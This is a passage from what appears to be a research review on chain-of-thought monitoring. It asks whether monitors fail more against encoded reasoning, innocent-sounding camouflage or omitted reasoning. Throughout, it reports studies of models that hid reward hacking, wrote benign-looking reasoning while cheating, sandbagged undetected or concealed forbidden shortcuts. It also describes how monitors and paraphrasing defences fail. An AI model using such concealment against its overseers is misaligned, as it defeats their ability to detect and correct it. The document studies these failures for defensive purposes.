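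This puts the failures at level 1 or above. To test whether they reached level 2, the researchers took chains of thought that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where its answer settled. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt but kept the reasoning up to that point unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex, and about 14% for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence must therefore have come through changes in the reasoning, which almost never acknowledged that influence. A monitor reading this reasoning would have seen a plausible diagnosis without the factor that decided it.

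These results refute the general claim that necessary reasoning is monitorable, at least for fairly small models, since the largest the researchers tested had 31 billion parameters. They don't show how often the same thing happens with misconduct. A patient's sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, and training may never have given the model a reason to mention or conceal it.

Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower version of the claim, that monitoring will work at level 3.m if m is large enough. They think Emmons and colleagues, who found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability, probably tested tasks at this level. Duzan and Cooper Stickland offer more mixed evidence. They replaced some of their passing remarks with scattered facts that the model had to connect to learn, for instance, that an airline had links to a company fined over unpaid wages. Most of the models needed to make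 six connections, and two needed fifteen. The monitor's catch rate on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, so it still missed about half. Perhaps the models needed written reasoning to discover the link but could then let the link influence their choice without writing any more.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* is more optimistic about such omissions. It accepts that unmentioned influences may cause some harmful behaviour but argues that they don't allow complex scheming, because a model can apply much less intelligence to plans it has to keep out of its chain of thought. That is a good reason to worry less about elaborate plots that never appear in the text. It is little reassurance about hard-coding, because an agent may need almost no reasoning to decide to cheat, even if it needs pages to write the code.

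## Which strategy monitors handle worse, and why

A monitor can fail to understand what an agent wrote, or it can understand the text and misjudge the conduct. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues derive a limit on how much these errors can reduce a practical monitor's accuracy, compared with an ideal monitor that reads the same chain of thought and makes neither error.

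### Two sources of error

The analysis uses four variables. X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output and Y is the property the monitor is looking for. In the delivery example, X is the company's request, O is the agent's code and Y is whether that code merely stores the test answers. The monitor sees X and Z and has to predict Y.

The ideal monitor has π(O | X, Z), the probability that the agent will produce each possible output after that reasoning, and g(Y | X, O), the correct verdict on each output. To predict Y, it averages the correct verdicts, weighting each by the probability of its output.

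A practical monitor has only estimates. Call its prediction of the output q(O | X, Z) and its own verdict on an output v(Y | X, O). If accuracy is the share of runs in which a monitor's best guess about Y is right, then

Acc(ideal) − Acc(practical) ≤ √(2ε)

Here ε is the average relative entropy between the ideal monitor's probabilities for Y and the practical monitor's. This is the measure D that Cachin used for hidden messages, but in nats, which come from natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It has a limit of its own:

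ε ≤ average of D(π || q) + average of D(g || v)

The information gap is the average of D(π || q), and it grows as the monitor gets worse at predicting what the agent will do after writing its reasoning. The elicitation error is the average of D(g || v), and it grows as the monitor gets worse at judging outputs, even when it knows exactly what they are.

Suppose the information gap is 0.02 nats and the elicitation error is 0.005 nats. For scale, a monitor that estimates a 60% chance when the true chance is 50% is off by about 0.02 nats, and one that estimates 55% is off by about 0.005.

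| Errors present | ε is at most | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.025 | √0.05, or about 22 points |
| Elicitation error only | 0.005 | √0.01, or 10 points |
| Information gap only | 0.02 | √0.04, or 20 points |

Removing the information gap more than halves the limit, while removing the elicitation error lowers it by only about 2 points.

The formula gives a ceiling on the shortfall, which can be far above the real value. Suppose the agent is certain to cheat in one run out of ten, and the monitor puts the chance at 1% in those runs but is perfect in all the others. Then ε is 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46 nats, and the ceiling is 96 points, while the real shortfall is 10. Once ε reaches 0.5 nats, the ceiling is 100 points and no longer limits the shortfall at all. The decomposition is therefore more useful for classifying failures than for estimating their size.

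### Where encoding, camouflage and omission fit

Encoding seems to contribute to the information gap, and camouflage to the elicitation error. If the delivery agent's reasoning is unreadable, the monitor can't predict the code that will follow, even if it would recognise a hard-coded function on sight. If the agent writes that it will store the twenty results as a sensible way to handle known cases, the monitor correctly predicts the code but wrongly approves it.

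Omission fits neither camouflage nor encoding, because even the ideal monitor has only the prompt and the reasoning. Suppose half of the runs are hard-coded and the agent writes the same derivation of a pricing rule in all of them. The ideal monitor can then only guess which runs are hard-coded, and it is right half the time. A practical monitor that does equally well has no shortfall relative to the ideal one, but it is useless because it does no better than chance.

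A separate formula covers this loss. Let δ be the ideal monitor's advantage in accuracy over an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning reveals about Y beyond what the prompt already does. If it reveals nothing, δ is zero. Reasoning can reveal a great deal about the output and still be no help. The delivery agent's notes might allow a reader to predict every variable name in the function but not whether the pricing rule is missing.

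Readable but misleading text is harder to classify. For example, an agent might describe a general solution and then hard-code the tests. If the same description appears just as often in honest runs, even the ideal monitor can't tell the two kinds of run apart, and the failure is omission. If the agent hard-codes nearly every time it writes that description, the ideal monitor would account for this pattern and an ordinary monitor probably wouldn't. By the definitions, the failure then counts as an information gap, although nothing in the text is encoded.

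Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained small models both to pass a task's checks and to get a monitor's approval. In all three main experiments, the monitor became less accurate while the average legibility of the reasoning stayed at or above 3.95 out of 4. The mutual information between reasoning and output also fell, which suggests that much of the problem was information missing from the reasoning. The legibility rating, which comes from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, isn't designed to detect a model that plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one.

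The definitions also don't account for persuasion, which is central to camouflage. The verdict v depends on the prompt and the output but not on the reasoning, so a monitor that would flag the delivery function by itself, but accepts it after reading the agent's excuse, has no single v. This is easy to fix by letting v depend on the reasoning as well. The proof still works because it deals with one prompt and one chain of thought at a time. Persuasion then counts as elicitation error, which matches how the researchers use the term, since one of their examples is monitors distracted by misleading rationalisations.

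The analysis also assumes that the prompt and the output determine Y. They do determine whether the code stores test answers, but not whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to properties of the model itself.

### Which error is probably larger

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, because these models have little ability to reason steganographically. They add that many known monitoring failures are elicitation errors, including cases where text planted in the transcript takes control of the monitor. They think the information gap could become the larger error if a model did reason steganographically.

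They didn't measure how the two errors compare, and their reason explains only part of the information gap. A model that can't hide messages can still skip steps or drift into private shorthand, and a monitor may then predict its behaviour badly.

There is better evidence that a monitor's judgement can fail even when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had an AI model look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded its analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 test cases, the jury gave the right grade 42% of the time, while grading everything as correct would have scored 53%. It did better when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest,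 but not significantly better than grading everything as correct.

In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program copy more data than it had room for. All three jurors accepted this claim, but it was wrong because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the first null character. Across this model and two others, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the researchers made the grading rules stricter, the jury graded almost nothing as correct.

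A human expert who saw the same inputs agreed moderately well with the original human grades, so the material was not the obstacle. These were honest technical mistakes, though, so the study shows how large elicitation error can be on a specialised task, but not how much an agent's wording could add to it.

### The agent's own model as the monitor

If the monitor predicts outputs exactly as the agent would, q equals π and the information gap is zero. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues call this policy-as-monitor and use it to explain Stickland and Korbak's 2025 finding that a model trained to write steganographic reasoning was its own best monitor. In the worked example, policy-as-monitor would cut the largest possible shortfall from 22 points to 10.

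Using a copy of the delivery agent as the monitor does not reduce the elicitation error. If training has taught the agent that storing test answers is good engineering, a copy with the same training will probably agree. When the agent's wording is plain enough for any monitor to predict the code, the information gap is already close to zero, so the copy has no advantage.

The copy may even be a worse judge than another model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate how correct or risky actions were. The models tended to be more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user submitted the same action in a new conversation. The effect was strongest when the model had actually just generated the action.

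In one coding test, a model rating code in a new conversation ranked working code above faulty code about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own code in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In another test, a model's bias toward its own code made it five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

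Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself produce this leniency, so a developer can probably avoid most of it by giving the transcript to a fresh copy. But that may bring back some of the information gap, because a copy that reads the transcript as someone else's work, instead of continuing from the agent's own reasoning, may be worse at predicting the agent's next step. Khullar and colleagues also warn that the bias is easy to miss, because developers often test monitors on fixed examples that the monitors didn't write.

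### The argument that camouflage is harder

The case for treating camouflage as the harder problem has four premises:

1. Unreadable text is rare in honest work.
2. Monitors can therefore treat it as suspicious.
3. Encoding makes the agent worse at its task.
4. Ordinary wording has none of these drawbacks.

How rare unreadable text is depends on the model. The Bayes calculation showed that the alarm quickly loses value as honest runs become harder to read, which language drift could cause. Developers' statements from 2026 are partly reassuring. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones, but described its chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

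Those statements suggest that missing reasoning accounts for more of the decline than unreadable reasoning. If so, unreadable text is still rare enough to be useful as a warning, at least for Gemini. But both companies relied mainly on private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. The argument also doesn't address the growth of missing reasoning, because leaving reasoning out is neither encoding nor camouflage.

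### Steganography also looks ordinary

Successful steganography defeats the second premise, because the monitor has no odd text to flag. It would also be worse for monitors than camouflage. A camouflaged account contains the information the monitor needs, so a more capable monitor, or the same one with more time, might recognize what it describes. A perfectly hidden message gives the monitor neither a warning nor that information. The conclusion that camouflage is harder to catch therefore depends on agents being unable to use steganography well, so the premise about its difficulty for the agent is the most important of the four.

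Several results support that premise. In Schulz and colleagues' tests, concealed reasoning was the hardest skill to learn. Letting a model design its own scheme didn't help; after reinforcement learning, it still did only slightly better than chance. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* tentatively attributes a similar loss of accuracy to translating thoughts into an unusual form, which competes for computation with solving the problem. In a test that METR (2025) describes, older models struggled to get past a monitor when they had to solve a difficult science question while making their reasoning appear to be about another subject.

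A model may learn to conceal its reasoning even when this makes it less accurate. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. The model learned to leave out steps. The monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning, but the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60% because it couldn't always do the missing steps internally.

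The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that made the model's own answer predictable, which discouraged omission. In one of five runs, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved almost all the equations. In three, it left out fewer steps and sometimes wrote mistakes that it ignored in its final answer. In the last, it switched to reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode, and then failed at the equations. The monitor in that run had instructions to accept incomplete reasoning, so the conditions weren't quite the same. A larger Qwen model didn't face the same trade-off between fooling the monitor and solving the equations, at least when it could leave steps out.

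The best reason to doubt the third premise is that training may remove the disadvantage. On the task with many arbitrary choices, Schulz and colleagues also tried rewarding only the final answer, which is closer to how developers train models. They gave the model a hiding scheme but didn't reward it for using the scheme. A mid-sized Qwen model learned nothing within the training budget. Within 30 training steps, a much larger one had started using the scheme and was getting every answer right with it.

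The researchers also tested whether successful models were using their hidden notes by changing one value in them. No model then recovered the correct sequence beyond the first three or four positions, and most carried the error forward. This is good evidence that the models were using the hidden text as memory. One favourable task doesn't show that agents could do the same in ordinary work, but the difference between the two Qwen models is a reason not to assume that the difficulty will last.

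The disadvantage is also small for short messages, since an agent can tell another agent which of two options to choose without doing any hidden reasoning.

### Ordinary wording has costs too

Concealing a task can make it harder for a model, even without a code. Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* that two Claude models succeeded at a harmful task 32 to 45 percentage points less often when they had to conceal it in plain language.

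That result counts against the fourth premise, but perhaps less than it seems. The researchers chose tasks that required written reasoning, and the models had to hide the revealing parts of it. An agent that openly lists its steps and misdescribes only their purpose can still use its written reasoning, so its performance should suffer less. Simple misconduct also requires little written reasoning. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that openly available models, trained to satisfy both a task's checks and a monitor, learned to write benign-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. One of the two settings was a set of basic programming problems.

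Camouflage also has a drawback that encoding lacks, because it leaves the relevant facts in the text and works only if the monitor misjudges them. The monitor can question each description the agent gives or compare it with the company's request, but it can't check facts that a good enough code hides.

### When the action gives the agent away

*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Shiromani and Richter also found innocent-sounding reasoning most damaging in such cases. The objection that wording hardly matters if the agent's actions are plainly wrong doesn't cover them.

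The objection applies at least as strongly to encoding. A monitor that reads the finished code doesn't need to predict it from the reasoning. If the code is enough to tell whether the agent cheated, the monitor has the information it needs, though it can still misjudge it. Reading actions can therefore make up for unreadable reasoning more fully than it can protect a monitor from a persuasive excuse. An unreadable passage gives a monitor no argument for dropping a verdict it reached from the action, whereas Howe and Carroll's small monitors withdrew correct verdicts after reading the agent's reasoning. A more capable monitor rarely did.

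Actions are not always easy to judge, though. An ideal monitor that reads the output never does worse than one that reads only the reasoning, because the output determines Y. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues point out that a practical monitor can do better with the reasoning, since a plainly stated plan is easier to use than a clue buried in code. OpenAI had already observed this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). When the code is as ambiguous as the delivery function, both strategies deprive the monitor of its best evidence, the plainly stated plan, but encoding produces unreadable text that looks odd.

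The argument is therefore strongest when an agent normally writes clearly and its misconduct requires little reasoning but is hard to recognise from its actions. Hard-coding often fits this description. A long, complicated plot fits it less well, because the agent would need to reason in writing and would have more facts to explain away.

### What researchers have compared directly

Much of the argument combines results from separate studies that used different agents, monitors and false-positive rates. Only a few comparisons hold some of these constant.

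| Comparison | What stayed the same | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and euphemisms (Firoozfar and colleagues) | The models looking for them and the set of posts | People wrote the posts, and no agent took any action |
| Openly unreadable reasoning and reasoning inside ordinary-looking text (Schulz and colleagues) | The kinds of hidden problem and most of the models | It measures what models can learn, and includes no camouflage |
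| Omission and reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues) | The equations and the model acting as monitor | Only one run produced undecodable reasoning, under different instructions to the monitor |
| Plain and innocent-sounding reasoning (Shiromani and Richter) | The misconduct | It includes no encoding |

None of these studies gave one monitor both an encoded and a camouflaged account of the same misconduct. A fair test would do that, and would also include honest runs with odd-looking text or with explanations similar to the camouflaged ones. Otherwise, the monitor could catch everything by flagging whatever it couldn't read or whatever resembled an excuse. Researchers would also need to compare catch rates at the same false-positive rate.

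The social media posts come closest to such a test. On those posts, GPT-5.4 caught ciphers more often than euphemisms only after the researchers had described the disguises to it.

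## Which of the two AI models produce

A monitor's weakness against camouflage or encoding matters only if agents write that way. Most of the evidence suggests that they instead write readable reasoning that leaves out the misconduct. There is less evidence of camouflage, and encoding has appeared only in fairly special conditions. The evidence addresses three separate questions: whether models can disguise their reasoning when told to, whether training can lead them to disguise it when nobody asked, and whether disguise has appeared in systems that companies already use.

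### What models can do when told to

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a software bug, with an instruction about how to write the reasoning. The model might have to avoid certain words the problem calls for, write only in lower case, or add a given word to every sentence. Its score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

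All 13 reasoning models scored low, between 0.1% and 15.4%. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the conference paper on the same work, gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time. Models were better at following instructions in their final answers. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference, because the models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it.

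Larger models had somewhat more control. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer and after further reinforcement learning. One small model's score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. Telling models that a monitor was reading their reasoning raised their scores slightly.

In an online discussion of the study by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, one of the researchers guessed at two reasons why newer Claude models had less control than older ones. The newer models may have gone through more reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have put training pressure on the reasoning of older ones, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7. If so, training a model's reasoning directly may increase its control, while training on answers tends to reduce it.

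The news site Forkast reported that control scores rose from 16.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic measured slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview, and Google DeepMind found no more in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro after allowing for the length of the reasoning. In December 2026, AISI reported that newer models could better control what their reasoning showed when asked to. Taylor and colleagues, who track the properties that monitoring depends on, found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

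Part of the earlier difficulty may have been superficial. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) studied open models that begin nearly every chain of thought in the same way. Two of them gave the opening word "Okay" a probability of more than 98%, even when given instructions such as to write in capitals or Spanish, so they usually broke the rule at the first word. When the researchers intervened on the opening and supplied examples, average compliance in these two models rose by 34 and 41 percentage points.

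The gains were mainly in adding material and changing style. Leaving things out, such as a particular word, improved less consistently and seems to be a separate skill. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. Models that were good at leaving things out were also often harder to monitor, while those good at adding or restyling were, if anything, easier to monitor. Twelve models are too few to settle this, but a single control score may combine abilities that have very different implications for monitoring.

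None of these tasks tests semantic camouflage. Leaving out a word is a minor omission, and distorted spelling is a mild form of encoding. Camouflage means describing misconduct as something innocent, which a model could do without following any rule about capitals or forbidden words. The March 2026 scores were therefore reassuring about some ways of altering a chain of thought, but they were little evidence that models couldn't make misconduct sound innocent.

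### When training penalises particular words

A developer might penalise certain words in a model's reasoning because the words look bad to customers, or in the hope that removing them will also remove the behaviour they describe. Skaf and colleagues simulated this in 2025. They rewarded small models for correct answers and took reward away whenever the reasoning contained a banned string, but never told the models to hide anything.

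In the first of three tasks, the model had to multiply two numbers without using a list of terms for multiplication. It switched to an unlisted term each time the researchers lengthened the list, even after the list had grown to about 70 entries. Any competent reader could still have followed the working, so this hardly counts as encoding.

The second task required the model to track a coin through a series of flips without naming the sides. The model used arbitrary letters instead, which require a key to decode, though the key is easy to guess. Its answers depended on these letters. When the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed letter, regardless of how the coin had landed, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only one of the three main training runs arrived at a working substitution within six hours.

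In the third task, the model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and it was penalized for using the characters' names. Its performance fell at first as it stopped using the names, then recovered as it found other ways to refer to people. Some of these were as transparent as nicknames. It also replaced names that appeared only in the test stories, which it had never been penalized for using, so it had learned to replace names in general and not just memorized a list of substitutes.

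Skaf and colleagues worry that a model penalised for something trivial, such as swearing, could learn to hide it and then hide dangerous plans too. They didn't test that. The generalisation they did find was across characters' names, which is easier because names form a much more clearly defined category than bad intentions.

### When a monitor judges the meaning

A language model acting as monitor would have seen through most of those synonyms. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used one in their training runs, and built a shortcut into each of three tasks:

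| Task | What earned the task reward | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Basic programming | Passing two tests that the model could see | Hard-coding the two answers |
| Difficult maths | A correct answer or any negative number | Answering with a negative number |
| Translating theorems into Lean, a formal language | A statement that Lean accepted as well formed | Writing a trivial statement with no relation to the theorem |

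The monitor read the problem and the chain of thought and decided whether the model was really solving the task. In some runs, the model received extra reward when the monitor decided that it was.

In the programming task, this seemed to work at first, and the model cheated less for about 400 training steps. Then it learned to write reasoning that satisfied the monitor and went back to hard-coding the answers.

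In the other two tasks, the model concealed its use of a shortcut even when it was trained on the answer alone, with no reward for pleasing a monitor. Its reasoning read like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, but its answer used the shortcut. Rewarding the model for the monitor's approval made this mismatch worse.

The coverage scores rate, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning accounts for the answer. With pressure from the monitor, the average rose from 2.1 to 3.3 in maths and from 0.8 to 1.7 in programming, yet the monitor became less accurate in both tasks. The reasoning looked more complete but contained less information about what the model would do. In the Lean task, the score stayed close to 1 with or without this pressure.

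The researchers had encouraged the cheating by first training the programming model on some examples of hard-coding and by giving the maths model hints about negative answers. These runs are therefore poor evidence of how often models start to cheat, but better evidence of what happens to the reasoning afterwards, because the researchers gave the models no comparable help with concealment.

In their separate experiment with equations, the researchers tried to elicit steganography. Their instructions suggested that the model use a variety of languages while thinking. The model did so, but the monitor could read those languages, and the model generally did nothing more to hide its reasoning.

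### When the reward itself is wrong

A cleaner test has since shown concealment without pressure from a monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three openly available models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the model earned reward only by exceeding it. In another, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally and earned the most by favouring whichever came from a Gemini model. In the third, it had to write code that passed some tests and failed others. Control models got the same prompts with correct rewards.

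The models learned the rewarded behaviours. All of them exceeded the word limit every time, they showed the bias towards Gemini in at least 93% of cases, and 59% to 67% of their programs passed only some of the tests. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning flagged 18% of these violations on average.

The models mostly reasoned about the task as the prompt stated it. A model might think about how to stay within the word limit and then write three times as much. In some of the coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The models may have kept discussing the prompt as they did before training, while the reward changed only their answers, so it is hard to call this deception.

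Some of the reasoning still hinted at an overlong answer, for example by listing a great many topics to cover. When the researchers gave this reasoning to a copy of the model that had never trained on the task, the copy exceeded the length limit about as often as it did after reasoning that openly favoured doing so. A stronger monitor made some use of such lists. In the judging task, however, it did no better than a weaker monitor, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

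The effect didn't require a contradiction between prompt and reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor did worse on two of the models and better on the third, which happened to list more topics. A more serious limitation is that the rewards were wrong every time. Developers' rewards are presumably right most of the time, so the effect could be weaker in ordinary training, but we can't tell from this study how much weaker.

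### Does the kind of penalty predict the strategy?

Together, the training experiments suggest that models penalized for using particular words replace them with other words, while models penalized for what their text means produce prose that reads well.

| Experiment | What the model lost reward for writing | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Skaf and colleagues | Listed words and symbols | Synonyms, nicknames or arbitrary letters |
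| Farquhar and colleagues' loan summaries | Anything a language model read as a reference to nationality | Ordinary assessments with a slanted tone |
| Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, with a monitor | Reasoning that a language model judged to be cheating | Genuine-looking reasoning that left out the shortcut |
| Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, without a monitor | Nothing | The same, in two of three tasks |
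| Yan and Hewitt | Nothing | The task as stated in the prompt, or very little |

The pattern arises because a word list misses synonyms that aren't on it, so a model only has to find one. A language model used as a monitor recognises most synonyms, so the text has to leave the subject out or give a misleading impression of it.

The experiments also differ in whether the model needed the penalised content. In the coin task, the model couldn't track the coin without recording which side was up. Skaf and colleagues also penalised very short responses in that task, which removed the easiest way to avoid the listed words. By contrast, a model can give a negative answer to a maths problem without first writing that it plans to. Whether the model needs the content may predict its strategy better than the kind of penalty does.

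The experiment with equations offers a little support for this. Only one run ended in undecodable reasoning, and in that run omission was less useful because of an extra reward for predictable answers and a monitor that tolerated missing steps. A larger model facing the same monitor without the extra reward took much longer to fool it, but eventually did so in 90% of cases. A single run is very weak evidence, and nobody varied the penalty while keeping the task fixed.

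Judging the meaning does not rule out hidden messages either. Schulz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues in which reinforcement learning against a monitor taught models to pass concealed messages. Howe and Carroll did not penalise their models' reasoning, yet the models produced something close to camouflage when they argued in plain English that a principle supported the behaviour it forbade.

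A clean result from a language-model judge is therefore more worrying than odd words that appear after a developer adds a word filter. A capable monitor can probably read the odd words, but a judge's approval is weak evidence of good behavior if the developer has trained the agent to satisfy that judge.

### What developers have seen

The best information about current products comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's distinction between tests that left the model alone and tests that gave it an incentive to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that Astra was harder to monitor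 than its predecessor at most output lengths, even for a monitor with the full context, so the decline wasn't limited to unusually terse reasoning.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning. It concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

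That conclusion fits the experiments, in which models easily left things out but had difficulty with hidden reasoning. It isn't proof, because good steganography is hard to detect. Schulz and colleagues, who also knew of no production model that reasoned steganographically, give three possible explanations: current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models lack control over it, or the skill is hard to learn. Astra's much higher control score weakens the second explanation. The other two may still hold, but OpenAI's finding can't show which is responsible.

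OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depend at all on a model's reasoning, a model that writes fewer incriminating things there will also draw fewer flags.

Unreadable text doesn't seem to be the main problem for Google DeepMind either, since Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning stayed readable. Real incidents suggest the same. METR observed in October 2026 that recent incidents had left ample evidence, which suggests that the agents involved either didn't try to hide what they were doing or weren't good at it. This doesn't show that hidden incidents are rare, since METR would be unlikely to learn of an incident that left no evidence.

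The complication comes from an OpenAI report on agents that had interfered with misalignment monitoring. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because the originals were hard to follow. Odd wording can therefore accompany real misconduct, though it may just be the language drift that also affects honest runs. OpenAI could interpret the text, so its meaning was evidently recoverable.

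Some models have tried to cover up what they did. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR study from February and March 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta often took forbidden shortcuts, and a few tried to hide having done so. akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* gives a secondhand account of tests at Anthropic. In one case, the model came across an answer it wasn't supposed to have and submitted it with a deliberately widened margin of error, reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". A monitor could have caught that from the reasoning. In other episodes, according to the same account, the written reasoning showed no sign of concealment, but the model's internal activity suggested it.

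An agent that covers up an action without disguising its reasoning may still reveal that reasoning in its notes. METR judged in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that models of the time would find it very hard to defeat monitors that also read their notes. Astra, released three months later, puts less in its notes that would incriminate it.

### Unwritten reasoning

An agent that works something out without writing it down uses neither encoding nor camouflage, because the text the monitor reads contains no coded message to decode and no excuse to question.

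A model's reasoning can be missing from its text even when it writes a lot. Skaf and colleagues distinguish reasoning that depends on the particular words, as it did on the letters in the coin task, from reasoning that a model carries out internally while it writes. In the second case, the model may need the extra computation that comes with producing more text, but the words needn't reflect that computation, so a monitor could interpret them all correctly without finding any sign of the plan. Davies and Bearman compare such text to scaffolding.

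Models are becoming better at working without text. OpenAI found this with Astra, and AISI found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, the press has reported that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, Astra's design weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that a long series of dependent steps has to appear in writing, because a looped model can pass information through some layers again without writing anything.

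Missing text is also hard to interpret. An agent that writes only "Output code" may have found the task easy, or it may have learned to leave things out. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding, from one of its tests, that merely telling Astra about a chain-of-thought monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Task difficulty can't explain that change, but a single test doesn't establish how often it happens or what the model left out.

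The change may matter less for hard-coding than for elaborate plots, because the delivery agent never needed much reasoning to decide to store twenty answers. An older model might have written the decision down anyway. A newer one may go straight to the code, leaving the monitor with only the table of stored charges to judge from.

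## Which checks work against which strategy

Besides using a better monitor, an operator who doubts a monitor's verdict can reword the agent's text, test whether the agent needed that text, examine the finished work, compare the run with honest ones, train the agent to reason more openly, or look at its internal activity. Some of these checks work against encoding but not against semantic camouflage, while others work however the agent words its account.

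### Rewording the text

Paraphrasing means having another model restate the agent's reasoning in different words. Suppose the delivery agent hides its plan in a pattern of word choices. Rewording changes those choices, so the pattern disappears, and a later step that reads the new version can't recover the plan. If the text is openly unreadable, the paraphraser may translate it, garble it or copy it unchanged, depending on how much of it the model can interpret.

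An ordinary-sounding account survives paraphrasing. If the agent calls the stored results a sensible way to handle known cases, an accurate paraphrase might call them a practical way of dealing with familiar orders. The claim is the same, so a monitor that accepted the original has no new grounds for flagging it. A paraphraser could correct the claim only if it first recognised it as misleading, which is the monitor's job. Paraphrasing can't repair an unfaithful chain of thought either, because the text contains no encoded message to disrupt.

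Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues measured the difference with their six conventions for signalling nationality in loan summaries, which all gave 100% accuracy before any rewording. They had another model reword the summaries, using either a mild prompt with an emphasis on keeping every detail or an aggressive prompt with instructions to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden message.

| What carried the signal | Accuracy after mild rewording | Accuracy after aggressive rewording |
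|---|---|---|
| Heading style | 100% | 61% |
| List style | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence construction | 50% | 52% |
| Added doubts about the applicant | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The 38% is worse than guessing, which would give about 50%, perhaps because the paraphraser often swapped one of the two words for the other and so reversed the signal. The last two conventions put the signal in the meaning of the summary, so a paraphrase that keeps the meaning also keeps the signal. The slanted tone in the original loan experiment was a signal of this kind.

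Aggressive rewording also damaged the content. A model that compared paraphrases with the originals flagged lost or changed content in 16% of the aggressive versions and 3% of the mild ones. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. Others replaced exact figures with vague phrases. These errors made applicants look better on the whole. On summaries with no hidden signal, a separate model's accuracy rose from 71% to 74% for applicants it should have accepted and fell from 67% to 59% for those it should have rejected. Paraphrasing might also make an agent's conduct look more innocent, so a monitor should probably see the original as well.

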